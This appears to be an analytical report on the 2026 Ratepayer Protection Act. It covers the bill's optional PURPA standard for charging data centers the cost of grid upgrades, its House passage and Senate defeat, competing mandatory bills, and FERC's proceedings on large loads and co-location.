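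The dissenting justices thought the law took over part of a state's government. Justice Lewis Powell objected to the federal rules on how state agencies must conduct their hearings, according to a summary by the Environmental Law Reporter (1982). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by two others, also objected to the duty to consider the standards. She wrote that the majority would permit Congress "to kidnap state utility commissions", and that commissions busy with federal proposals would have less time for local ones.

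O'Connor's practical concern applies to the bill to some extent, because a small commission facing several rate cases would have to hold another proceeding, perhaps on a rule its state had little use for. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3628, State Planning for Reliability and Affordability Act* (2025) suggests that the burden would be modest. That bill would also have added a must-consider standard to PURPA, on whether utilities should secure power plants able to run continuously for at least 30 days. The office estimated that it would not affect the federal budget and would raise states' administrative costs slightly, by less than the $103 million threshold that federal law sets for significant mandates on other governments.

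The 1982 ruling made the bill's approach legally safe, but Congress could have taken a different one. Although the majority noted that the Court had never explicitly approved a federal command to states to make and enforce regulations, it held that Congress could regulate private utilities' retail sales directly. Congress could therefore, in principle, have imposed a binding rule on utilities or data centers, so leaving the decision to the states was largely a political choice.

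### Would the bill have made Big Tech pay?

The bill would have required state commissions to "consider a strategy" for making data centers pay their own way, as a press release from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) explains. It would not have ensured that data centers paid, although politicians often described it that way. When the full committee approved the bill in July, Guthrie said in the same press release that it "will ensure that data centers pay their own way".

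Castor explained the standard more clearly in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks July 21 2026* (Castor, 2026), telling colleagues that under the act "the data center pays for its own upgrades, not the rest of us". Her summary is accurate, and the standard uses the word "shall" throughout. But most of PURPA's other standards also use "shall". The net metering standard says that each utility "shall make available" the service, and states have always been free to reject that standard.

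According to Ripon Advance's *Evans' bipartisan bill to protect electric customers passes House committee* (2026), a summary from Evans's staff described federal standards for state regulators to use when reviewing proposals for new large customers. The article itself describes them as standards for states "to consider", which is closer to the bill's text.

Technology companies would have owed nothing under the bill until a state adopted the standard and a utility applied it to a new customer. The Congressional Budget Office found that H.R. 3628 imposed no mandate on private companies, and the same reasoning seems to apply to this bill. Even in a state that adopted the standard, the customer might be a developer that builds data centers and rents them out. The developer would probably try to pass the cost on to the technology company renting the building, but that would depend on the lease.

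Travis Fisher, an energy expert at the libertarian Cato Institute, liked the goal but said that neither the bill nor the pledge had much force. In the institute's *Data-Center Ratepayer Measures Lack Enforcement, Cato Energy Expert Says* (2026), he called this a "thoughts and prayers" approach and asked instead for reforms to increase competition in electricity. His criticism is correct about adoption, since nothing in the bill could have forced a state to protect its customers, but it is less fair to the procedure. A public hearing with written findings would have let consumer advocates question a utility about its data center contracts, and a commission that refused to act would have had to do so openly.

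### What might have changed

The research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a shift already under way as more states adopt large-load tariffs (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). The spread of state tariffs supports that view, since the bill would have excused many of the utilities in the 37 states that already had a tariff or service rule approved or under consideration.

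The bill would have had the greatest effect where nobody had yet held a proceeding. That includes the other 13 states and, within the 37, the utilities that had not proposed a tariff. Some of those places may have had few data centers. For them, the benefit would have been having rules in place before the first large customer arrived and the commission came under pressure to approve a particular project.

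The bill could also have influenced public utilities and cooperatives, whose own boards would have had to hold the hearing and publish a decision. A board that wants a new data center for its tax revenue or electricity sales may not be neutral, but its customers would at least have seen its reasoning.

The smallest of these utilities would have been exempt. PURPA's rate standards cover only utilities that have sold more than 500 million kilowatt-hours a year to retail customers, an average of about 57 MW. One large data center can use that much by itself, but a growing utility is not covered immediately. If a small cooperative first passed the threshold in 2028, when its first data center opened, PURPA would apply to it from 2030, after it had already built the lines and signed the contract.

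A national model could also have helped states that were willing to act. A commission could have adopted the federal wording instead of drafting its own, and a utility negotiating with a large developer could have cited it as the normal standard. The bill's rule also goes further than many existing terms because it covers the full cost even after a contract ends. It is doubtful that this would have led states to strengthen their tariffs, since states that already had tariffs had the least obligation to reconsider them.

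### Costs outside the rule

The standard covers only the cost of upgrades. Even if the 300 MW campus in the example paid its entire $600 million, its demand could still raise wholesale and capacity prices for everyone else. PURPA's rate standards do not apply to wholesale sales, so a state could not have used the standard to change how those markets set prices.

The rule would be easiest to apply to power plants where a single utility owns them and sells their output to households. A commission there could identify a plant built for a data center and charge the data center for it. In Ohio and several other PJM states, competing suppliers sell the electricity and the utility builds no plant for the data center, so the utility may have no "generation upgrade" whose cost it could recover.

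Transmission costs raise a similar problem. A state commission has to accept the total that FERC approves, though it can divide that total among retail customers so that data centers pay more. But Maryland's consumer advocate alleges that data centers in another state made a transmission line necessary. If so, Maryland's commission has no power over the customers that caused the cost.

The bill would not have covered upgrades for data centers already under contract. Even if all seven states had adopted the standard, the customers already paying for the $4.3 billion of connection projects that the Union of Concerned Scientists found for 2024 would have kept paying for them through their rates. The bill also would not have covered capacity bought for data centers that never open, unless a utility had built something for them.

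## House passage and Senate defeat, July to September 2026

The full Energy and Commerce Committee took up the bill on 20 July, almost three weeks later than Guthrie had planned. The week before, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had introduced a Senate version, S. 5028. Both left the final decision to the states. Husted's bill covered only data centers, while the House bill still covered factories too.

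### Narrowing the bill to data centers

Just before the session, committee leaders released a substitute text limited to sites that use electricity mainly for computing and data storage, as Davidson (2026) reported in *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Its definition of these sites matched the one in Husted's bill word for word.

Heavy industry had asked for the change. The Industrial Energy Consumers of America had warned in June that the original definition could include its members' factories. That group and the American Iron and Steel Institute both endorsed the new text. Kevin Dempsey, the institute's president, said the new text would let steelmakers keep investing in American manufacturing (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*).

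The Data Center Coalition said it had backed the original version but objected to this one. Its president, Josh Levi, complained that the committee had chosen to "single out the data center industry" and had left Americans exposed to the cost of serving other industries as they grow.

Levi was right that other industries can leave customers with stranded costs. The manufacturers argued that they had not caused the recent surge in demand, which is a good reason to deal with data centers first but not a reason to make other customers pay for a power plant that a new steel mill needs. Still, the change made little practical difference, because a state could have written a wider rule under its own law.

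Data center companies had another reason to object, because they have argued that regulators should treat them like other large power users, and the substitute would have put the opposite view into a federal standard. Davidson noted that the change could lead to lawsuits. A developer might claim unfair discrimination, much as Ohio's manufacturers have in their case against AEP Ohio's tariff.

Guthrie responded in a press release from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. He said members had met with the data center industry, state regulators and utilities, but that the committee was "uniquely positioned to stand up for families and communities" who pay the bills. He did not explain why the rule should leave out factories. Google and Microsoft, which had endorsed the earlier version, had not publicly changed their positions by 22 July.

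### The committee's 52–0 vote

The bill was the first item in the session, according to Siegel's *Energy and Commerce sets vote on data center energy bill* (2026). Members made opening statements on Monday evening and approved the bill 52–0 on Tuesday, 21 July. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026) mentions only one amendment to the bill, the substitute.

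The committee also approved five of the grid bills that the subcommittee had advanced in June. Ten members voted against the Advanced Transmission Technology to Reduce Rates Act (H.R. 9335), but the High-Capacity Grid Act, the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act and the Affordable Innovation for the Grid Act passed without opposition. In all, the committee approved 17 of the 29 bills on its agenda.

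Evans assured his colleagues that the bill "does not impose a federal mandate", which made it easier for Republicans to support but was also the Democrats' main complaint. Pallone, Matsui and Paul Tonko of New York all wanted Congress to do more, though none of them voted against the bill. Pallone called the energy bills a good start but said they did not do enough to make technology companies pay fully for the demand they create. Tonko told the committee, "We are not doing what this moment demands of us." In her opening statement, Matsui asked for a much broader law. She wanted data centers to run on clean power, pay for upgrades to local water systems and stay out of forests and wetlands, and companies to stop making deals with communities "in the dead of night".

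Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns on consumer issues, welcomed the unanimous vote as a sign of strong support in both parties but noted that states could decline to adopt the standard.

Guthrie had hoped the House would pass the bill before the August recess. When the committee voted, the House was due to leave Washington within days, and Davidson (2026) wrote in *House committee approves data center energy bill* that a floor vote was unlikely.

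### Pressure for a vote before the election

Republican leaders did not commit to a floor vote over the summer, according to Santaliz (2026) in *Scoop*. They changed course after Republicans in close races pressed them to act and signed on to the bill in large numbers, as Portuondo and Davidson (2026) reported in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*. The bill gained 35 Republican and seven Democratic co-sponsors, and 23 of the 42 joined between 27 August and 10 September.

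Public opposition to data centers helps explain the rush. In a University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 people in late August, 65 percent of respondents and 52 percent of Republicans said they would oppose an AI data center in their community, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Democrats had also been attacking Republican incumbents over high energy prices.

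President Trump made the issue harder for those candidates. On 31 August he wrote on social media that communities opposed to data centers were "backwards and poor", and urged them to "let Data Reign". Santaliz reported that the comments put Trump at odds with Republicans who were trying to distance themselves from data centers. Trump had also been criticizing any kind of AI regulation. Guthrie argued to colleagues that the bill was consistent with the White House's aims, an argument that was easier to make because the bill gave orders only to state regulators.

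On 10 September Santaliz reported that leaders would bring the bill to the floor the following week.

### The House vote of 16 September

The leaders used a fast-track procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments. A bill needs the support of two thirds of the members voting to pass this way. Democrats who wanted a mandatory rule therefore could not propose one and could only accept or reject the text as written.

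The House debated the bill on 15 September and passed it 417–3 on 16 September; passage required 280 votes. The Associated Press reported that 16 September was expected to be the members' last day in Washington before the midterm elections (*House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers*, ABC News, 2026). That week more than 100 Democrats had signed a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until Congress made progress on AI safeguards.

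The three votes against the bill came from Democrats Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Delia Ramirez of Illinois and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan. All three are progressives, and Portuondo and Davidson reported that some progressives had complained that the bill did not do enough to make technology companies pay. That is the most likely reason for their votes, although most progressives supported the bill.

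Pallone called the bill "imperfect" and promised it was "only the beginning" of Congress's work on data centers. He also said the president was out of touch with public concern. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, spent part of his speech on the benefits of data centers. He said extra tax revenue from one in Richland Parish had paid for bonuses of up to $50,000 for local teachers.

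Some members told voters the bill would do more than it could. Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) described it as legislation to "ensure" that companies, not families, were responsible for the cost of powering data centers. Among Democrats, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Votes to Protect Ratepayers from Data Center Price Hikes* (2026) made a similar promise in its title, and Congressman Emanuel Cleaver's *Congressman Cleaver Votes for Legislation to Protect Missourians* (2026) said he had voted to protect Missouri families from paying for new data centers. Missouri had already passed its own law, SB 4, so the bill's exemption might have excused many of the state's utilities from doing anything new. In July, Evans's office had more exactly described standards for states "to consider" (Congressman Gabe Evans, 2026).

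Allison Clements, a FERC commissioner from 2020 to 2024, thought the bill was useful as a sign of bipartisan support for what states and local governments were already doing. She told Roll Call that its direct effect would be "more limited".

### Two attempts in the Senate

Howland reported that the Senate had about three weeks of work left before the election and that ClearView Energy Partners thought it unlikely that the Senate would pass the bill in that time. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, said that quick passage would require unanimous consent. Under that procedure, the Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote unless any senator objects.

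Husted asked for unanimous consent on 17 September, the day after the House vote. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, objected because the standard would be voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). "It's not enough for us to tell states to consider making data centers pay," he said. He then asked the Senate to pass his own bill, which would require large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected and accused Democrats of obstruction.

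Thune said a second attempt would depend on how quickly the Senate finished other business, including a possible deal on energy permitting. The Senate first voted on the bill on 30 September, when a cloture motion, which ends debate and needs 60 votes, failed 57–43. Four Democrats voted in favor, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026): Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. Georgia has an unusually large stake in the issue because most of the new capacity Georgia Power plans is for large customers.

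The motion was only to begin debate on the bill, so Democrats could have voted for it, tried to make the standard mandatory, and still blocked the bill later if they failed. But a Senate majority leader can prevent amendments, so they had no guarantee of a vote on one. Any change would also have sent the bill back to the House, whose members had already left to campaign.

### Was a voluntary rule worth passing?

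The supporters' best argument was that the bill could become law immediately. The House had passed it almost unanimously, so Senate passage of the same text would have sent it straight to the president. "No other options remain," Husted told the Senate on 30 September. He was largely right about that month. Republicans had blocked Heinrich's bill, and even if the Senate had passed it, the House was not in session to vote on it. No stronger bill could therefore become law for the next several weeks.

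Congress could still have adopted a stricter rule after passing the bill. In the meantime, utilities and commissions that had never examined the question would have had to hold a hearing and publish a decision. Leaving the decision to them also had some merit, because a rule that protects customers in Ohio, where the grid is short of power, could be less useful in a state with plenty of spare capacity.

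Husted also argued that the data center industry would suffer if Congress did nothing. If people believed that every new data center would raise their bills, he said, more communities would reject the projects, construction would slow and China would gain ground. This argument depends on people trusting the new rule, and a standard that states could turn down might not reassure people worried about their power bills.

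Husted overstated the bill's effect when he said it would "lower electricity prices". The standard dealt with the cost of upgrades for future customers, so it could have prevented some increases but would have done little to reduce existing bills. If the bill had become law that autumn, states would have had until the autumn of 2028 to decide. In Ohio, Husted's own state, it would probably not have changed AEP Ohio's tariff or PJM's capacity prices.

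Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted data centers to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim". The opponents' argument is strongest for states that compete hard for data centers. These states have a reason to refuse the standard and offer easy terms, and their customers may be the ones who most need protection. States that wanted to protect their customers could already do so, and many had. An optional federal standard might therefore be adopted mainly where it made the least difference.

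A weak law could also have made a strong one harder to pass. Schumer said voters did not want to watch Republicans "give themselves a pat on the back" for accomplishing nothing. Members who could tell voters they had solved the problem would feel less pressure to return to it. The history of PURPA lends this some support, since Congress has added to the law's standards several times and has always let states refuse them. But that history does not show that the optional standards prevented binding ones, and Pallone had promised to keep working on the issue.

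The bill could have protected some customers even though states were free to refuse its standard. A commission that had not considered the matter might have adopted the standard after a hearing. The bill's value depended on how many commissions would have done this only because Congress told them to consider it. ClearView judged that the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing, which suggests that the number was small. If so, the Senate Democrats gave up little protection by blocking the bill, though it would also have done little harm.

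### Why House and Senate Democrats disagreed

Democrats in both chambers said the bill did not go far enough, Pallone in July and Heinrich in September. They differed over whether to pass it anyway, partly because Senate Democrats had more power to demand a better one.

Republicans held only a narrow majority in the House, so Democrats could have denied the bill the two-thirds vote it needed. But Republican leaders could then have brought it back under the regular rules and passed it with a simple majority. House Democrats would have delayed the bill by only a few days, and they would have opposed a popular cause just before an election. In the Senate, 41 members can hold up most legislation indefinitely, so Democrats there could hope to trade their votes for a mandatory rule, or could at least refuse to help pass a weaker one.

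The two parties also shared credit for the bill more evenly in the House. Castor had introduced it with Evans, so a yes vote helped a Democrat as well as a Republican. Both were among their parties' most vulnerable members. The election forecaster Inside Elections rated Evans's race a toss-up and Castor's redrawn Florida district as leaning slightly Republican.

In the Senate, the bill was closely associated with Husted. He was running in Ohio against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic former senator who had attacked him for supporting data centers as lieutenant governor. Inside Elections rated that race a toss-up too. Passing the bill would have given Husted an answer to Brown's attacks, and some Democrats voting on it had a strong interest in Brown winning.

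House and Senate Democrats also got different advice from their senior energy specialists. Pallone supported the bill as a start, and his committee's Democrats had worked on it for the five months since the April draft. Heinrich had introduced his own bill over the summer and opposed this one before it reached the Senate.

### What each party said about the other's motives

Thune said it was "difficult to conclude" that Senate Democrats had any reason for blocking the bill except to deny Republicans an election-year win. The charge is plausible because the House had passed the same text almost unanimously, with nearly every Democrat in favor. The Ohio race also gave Senate Democrats an obvious political reason to stop it.

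But Thune ignored the Democrats' repeated objection that the House bill was largely voluntary. Heinrich had already introduced a mandatory bill, and he criticized the House bill as "basically a voluntary structure" before the House voted. When he objected on 17 September, he offered his own bill instead. Democrats who only wanted to deny Husted a victory might have done the same, so this does not show what motivated each of them, but their objection was consistent and concerned the bill's central weakness.

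Democrats countered that the bill was mostly political messaging, as National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) reported. The timing supports them. House leaders hesitated all summer, then held the vote on what they expected to be the last day before the campaign. By then a wave of co-sponsors had joined, many from competitive districts. In the Senate, Mike Lee, whose committee handled energy bills, said on 21 July that he had not been following the bill. When Heinrich offered a stronger rule, a Republican objected.

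But the election does not explain everything the Republicans did. Guthrie had promised to act early in the year, and his committee held a hearing in April, long before most of the co-sponsors signed on. Heavy industry also campaigned successfully to be excluded from the definition, which suggests that companies expected some states to use the standard, since a purely symbolic bill would have given them little reason to worry.

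Both parties probably had mixed motives. Republicans had written a bill that responded to a real concern without requiring anything of technology companies, and they wanted to vote on it before November. Democrats had a serious objection, and in the Senate they also had a reason not to help Husted. After the vote on 30 September, senators prepared to leave Washington to campaign, and the bill went no further.

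## Bills that would have made payment mandatory

Martin Heinrich blocked the bill in the Senate on 17 September and offered his own GRID Savings Act instead. Other Democrats had introduced binding proposals earlier in the year. They disagreed about which costs data centers should pay and who should enforce payment, but they all raised the legal question of how far the federal government can regulate charges that states have traditionally set.

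After *FERC v. Mississippi*, the main obstacle is the Federal Power Act's boundary between interstate transmission and retail sales, rather than the Constitution. A large data center can fall on both sides of that boundary because it buys its electricity at retail but may connect directly to an interstate transmission line. States have historically handled such connections, but the Energy Department argues that FERC already has authority over them. Congress could settle the matter by amending the act, and each sponsor would have set the boundary in a different place.

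### Heinrich's GRID Savings Act

Heinrich introduced his proposal (S. 5199) on 3 August. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* (2026) compares it to the rules for new power plants. For two decades, companies connecting a plant to the grid have had to go through a detailed study, pay for the necessary upgrades and make a financial commitment. His bill would apply the same approach to very large customers.

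The U.S. Senate's *GRID Savings Act of 2026* would give FERC authority over these connections and one year to write a national rule. The bill covers new or expanded customers of at least 150 MW. A company could not get under that threshold by generating its own power, so a 200 MW data center with a 100 MW gas plant beside it would still count as 200 MW. A company might get under it by splitting its load among several connections, because the 150 MW must be behind a single point of connection, a condition also in the April draft of the House bill. The rule would apply to public utilities and cooperatives that own interstate transmission lines, but not to the main Texas grid.

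The customer would pay the full cost of facilities built only for its own use, such as a substation and a short line to the grid. It would also pay in advance for network upgrades (improvements to the shared transmission system), but would get that money back through credits against its transmission charges.

Suppose the 300 MW campus in the earlier example needs $50 million of equipment for its own connection, $200 million of network upgrades and $350 million of new power plants. Under Heinrich's proposal, the company would pay the $50 million without reimbursement and advance the $200 million. If its transmission charges were $20 million a year, credits would offset them for ten years, until the company had recovered the full $200 million. The utility would recover the cost of the network upgrades from everyone who uses the grid. The state would still decide who pays the $350 million for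 the power plants.

The advance therefore protects other customers mainly from a project that fails early. If the campus closed after six years, the company would have received $120 million in credits. FERC would have to decide whether the company could still claim the other $80 million.

Credits can be defended because, without them, the company would pay for the new equipment on top of the usual charge for the existing grid, even though its neighbors might benefit from the upgrades. But they make Heinrich's proposal less demanding than the voluntary standard he rejected, which would have charged the campus all $600 million in any state that adopted it. Latitude Media likewise called the House bill "more aggressive about cost-recovery" because it covered power plants and distribution lines as well as transmission. Heinrich's rule would raise less money from each data center, but states could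 not refuse it.

In *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* (Siegel, 2026), Heinrich says his proposal would give "teeth" to the companies' pledge. The proposal would enforce only part of the pledge, which also covers new power supply. In its statement, the committee more cautiously promises to protect families from paying for infrastructure that "only serves" new large customers.

### Security, disclosure and funding for regional lines

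FERC would also have to require financial security, in an amount and form it chose, to protect other customers if a large project did not go ahead or failed to meet its obligations. Posting security would not change who ultimately pays, so a company could not use a guarantee to avoid a cost assigned to it, and a utility could not treat the guarantee as an extra payment.

Utilities would have to tell the customer, the state commission and FERC how they had classified each facility, what it cost and how they would recover the money. This would help address Nick Myers's complaint that Arizona's commission cannot trace its transmission charges. A commission that knew which data center had caused a charge could assign the cost to that data center through retail rates.

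A company would rather have a $100 million line classified as a network upgrade, which earns credits, than as its own connection, which does not. The proposal would require a study to support each classification, and disclosure would let a state commission challenge it.

A company could also choose to pay for some or all of a regional transmission line in return for a right to use the capacity the line creates. If a data center company contributed $400 million to a $1 billion line that planners had approved, the region's customers would share the remaining $600 million. The company's money could not influence whether planners selected the line. The value to other customers would depend on how much of the line's capacity the company received, which FERC would define.

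### Schiff's ban on refunds

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced a stricter bill, the *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* (S. 4559), on 18 May. It would make customers above 50 MW pay for all the network upgrades that a study assigned to them and forbid FERC to approve any credit or refund. The campus in the example would never recover its $200 million and would still pay $20 million a year for the existing grid. The bill would protect other customers well, but the campus could end up paying for upgrades that also benefit them.

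Schiff's bill would also bar a large customer from connecting until it had guaranteed enough new generation, available when it needs power, and had agreed to cut its demand when the grid operator asked. These conditions would do more than an upgrade charge to limit increases in wholesale and capacity prices. In Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas, new plants at data center sites limited increases in wholesale prices. However, the generation requirement has no exception for places with spare power plants, where a data center could lower other customers' bills without building anything.

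Another clause would require a grid operator to count, in at least one of its forecasts, only data centers that had shown commitment, for example by signing a service agreement or posting collateral. Unbuilt data centers have already raised PJM's capacity charges, so a stricter forecast could save customers a lot of money. But the clause does not specify which forecast this applies to, so an operator could comply and still use a looser one in its capacity auction.

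Schiff left retail rates to the states and stated this twice in the text. Heinrich's proposal has no similar clause.

### The Power for the People Act

The *Power for the People Act of 2026* (H.R. 8241) would control when data centers connect to the grid as well as what they pay. Paul Tonko of New York introduced it in the House on 9 April, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland sponsored it in the Senate. The bill would give FERC 180 days to require a separate waiting list for data centers above 50 MW. Those that brought their own low-carbon power, avoided diesel backup generators and met certain labor standards would move ahead of the others.

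A grid operator could delay or refuse a data center that was likely to make electricity less reliable or less affordable for other customers. In PJM, which is already short of capacity, this rule could justify refusing almost any large data center that did not bring its own supply. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to build power plants, but in some regions the effect could resemble the moratorium Pallone had proposed.

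FERC would also order utilities to charge each data center for local transmission upgrades needed only because of that data center, on top of the usual rate for the existing grid. This rule would cover future connection projects like those the Union of Concerned Scientists found in PJM.

For retail rates, however, the proposal used the same optional procedure as the House bill. States would have to consider creating a separate rate class for data centers, with minimum charges and longer contracts, but could decline. As under the House bill, they would have two years to decide and would be exempt if they had already acted. Kathy Castor co-sponsored both bills.

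### Federal control of retail rates

The *No Harm Data Centers Act* (2026) (H.R. 8033), a U.S. House bill from Ohio Democrat Greg Landsman, would have taken the most authority from the states. Under the bill, FERC would take over from the states the approval of retail electricity rates for data centers above 50 MW, starting 90 days after the law took effect. Those rates would have to include the full cost of the power plants, transmission lines and distribution lines needed for data centers. Utilities could not pass any of that cost on to other customers, and FERC could fine violators up to $10 million a day.

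The House bill applied only to future customers, but Landsman's proposal has no such limit, so FERC would also set rates for existing data centers. The proposal would exempt cooperatives, publicly owned utilities, the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority and the main Texas grid.

FERC would have had three months to prepare for work that state commissions do in long rate cases, with staff who know each utility's costs. The text would also have been hard to apply in Ohio, Landsman's state, where competing suppliers sell the power and the local utility delivers it. The text covers companies that sell electricity, but it does not explain how a supplier's rate would recover the cost of the utility's lines.

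The table compares these proposals with the House bill.

| Proposal | Size of customer covered | Costs the customer must pay | Who sets the charges | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act (Evans and Castor) | At least 100 MW | All upgrades, if the state adopts the rule | States | None if a state declines |
| GRID Savings Act (Heinrich) | At least 150 MW | Its own connection, plus network upgrades that it later recovers through credits | FERC | Existing penalties in the Federal Power Act |
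| Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act (Schiff) | Over 50 MW | Studies and network upgrades, with no refund; must also arrange new generation | FERC | Existing penalties; no connection without new generation |
| Power for the People Act (Tonko and Van Hollen) | Over 50 MW | Local transmission upgrades; states consider the rest | FERC for transmission, states for retail rates | No connection outside the waiting list |
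| No Harm Data Centers Act (Landsman) | Over 50 MW | Power plants, transmission and distribution | FERC | Up to $10 million a day |

### Other proposals

The SHIELD Act (H.R. 7066) would put customers above 75 MW in a separate class and make that class pay for all the upgrades it needs, even if a facility later closed, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 7066*. This would protect households, but one data center could have to pay for equipment that another had abandoned.

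Some Republicans also wanted a larger federal role. Josh Hawley's *GRID Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which is separate from Heinrich's, defines a "Rate Effect Credit" as a payment to offset a data center's effect on other customers' rates. In principle, this could cover the higher capacity prices that upgrade charges miss. But calculating the credit would require an estimate of what rates would have been without the data center, and studies of that question disagree. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the POWER Up Act on 17 June to create uniform federal rules for connecting very large customers (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces Legislation to Modernize Rules for High-Power Grid Connections*, 2026).

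Marcy Kaptur's Ratepayer Justice Act (H.R. 9700) has a similar name but does not address what data centers pay. The Ohio Democrat wrote it in response to a scandal in which the utility FirstEnergy paid bribes for legislation that cost customers more than $1 billion. Under the bill, the government would take back money that utilities made through corruption and return it to their customers through tax credits or direct payments, according to her office's *Summary of the Ratepayer Justice Act and Commercial Power Accountability Act* (2026).

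### FERC's proceeding on large customers

The Energy Department had tried to get a binding rule without waiting for Congress. On 23 October 2025 it used its power to propose rules to FERC, asking for national standards on connecting customers of 20 MW or more to the transmission grid, according to the law firm White & Case. These customers would have paid for all their network upgrades, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The proposal also raised doubts about FERC's authority, because FERC had historically declined to regulate such connections.

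State regulators objected and asked FERC to respect their authority. In November, Heinrich and Mike Lee, the Republican chair of the Senate energy committee, supported FERC's decision to take up the issue. According to E&E News, they wanted FERC to ensure that households did not pay for large customers' connections, but also to keep honoring the division between federal and state authority. Heinrich's later proposal would have changed that division through legislation, but it did not give FERC control of retail rates.

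On 18 June 2026 FERC chose a narrower approach than the department had proposed. It ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority, including PJM, to show that their existing rules for large customers were fair or to propose new ones. The orders cover customers of at least 50 MW that connect at 69 kilovolts or more, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). FERC was concerned that PJM had no standard agreement requiring large customers to bear the costs and risks of their network upgrades, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026).

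FERC expected separate orders to work faster than a national rule, carry less risk of delay in court and leave more room for regional differences, according to the National Law Review. FERC did not fully settle how far its authority over connections extends. The Energy Department supported the change of approach. Analysts told Bloomberg Law that the orders would shield FERC, for now, from lawsuits over its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026).

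The orders do not cover utilities outside the six regions, but the law firm McGuireWoods noted that FERC left the original rulemaking open and could still act nationally. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators did not fix the problems themselves, as Howland reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026).

On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's own plan, which would have cut off large customers during shortages if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The decision shows how much harder it is to regulate a data center's power supply than its transmission costs under current law. Schiff's proposal would have required new generation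 and the ability to cut demand, but through an act of Congress.

FERC extended the grid operators' deadline for answering the June orders from August to mid-November, and they filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, while others concentrated on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes five operators' reforms. The June orders gave interested parties 30 days to comment on the responses, which would run to mid-December if FERC kept to that period, so the new rules were not yet in force when the December law was signed.

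### Data centers beside power plants in PJM

FERC has gone further with data centers built next to power plants, an arrangement called co-location. Such a data center takes much of its electricity directly from the plant but may rely on the grid when the plant is out of service. If it pays only for the power it usually takes from the grid, other customers can end up paying to keep its backup supply available.

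On 18 December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer customers serving these data centers three kinds of transmission service, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026):

- Full network service, with temporary interruptible service until the necessary upgrades are complete.
- Firm service for a fixed amount of power from the grid.
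- Non-firm service, which is available only when the grid has transmission capacity to spare and there is no emergency.

For example, a 500 MW data center beside a 400 MW plant could reserve 100 MW of firm service. At PJM's latest capacity price of $325 per megawatt per day, it would pay about $12 million a year for capacity, compared with $59 million for 500 MW. In return, it would need equipment to stop it from drawing more than 100 MW from the grid if the plant failed. With non-firm service, it would pay no capacity charge because PJM would not have to secure power plants for it, as JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains.

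These choices match the data center's payments to the grid service it needs, but other customers still face some risk. If the 400 MW plant previously supplied the public, they lose its output, and capacity prices could rise. Schiff's proposal would have required a replacement plant in that case.

In the order, FERC also claimed authority over connecting power plants to the interstate grid and over the transmission service that co-located data centers use. The order left states with exclusive authority over retail sales, retail rate design and the siting of power plants, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

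PJM filed revised rules in February 2026. On 18 June, the same day as the six orders, FERC accepted some of them, rejected others and told PJM to make further changes. It granted only some of the requests to reconsider the December decision. Developers therefore have the basic framework but not all of its final terms.

### Should the rules be federal?

Costs that cross state borders are the clearest reason for a federal rule. In Maryland's dispute over the cost of regional transmission lines, the state's commission cannot charge data centers in other states, and those states have little reason to charge them on Maryland's behalf, but FERC can change how PJM divides the cost.

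Federal rules could also keep states from offering cheap terms to attract data centers. Heinrich made a similar argument against moratoriums, telling Siegel that they would push data centers to "the places with the lowest standards". Differences in states' electricity rates could have the same effect. A common rule would also make it harder for a developer to request power in several states without paying a deposit in any of them, which would improve demand forecasts.

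So far, though, many states have been willing to charge data centers more. Latitude Media counted 18 states with a tariff designed for data centers, half led by Democratic governors and half by Republicans. The median size threshold for these tariffs is 50 MW, a third of Heinrich's. The tariffs are evidence against a general race to offer the weakest terms, but they are weak evidence of what the remaining states would do to win a large project.

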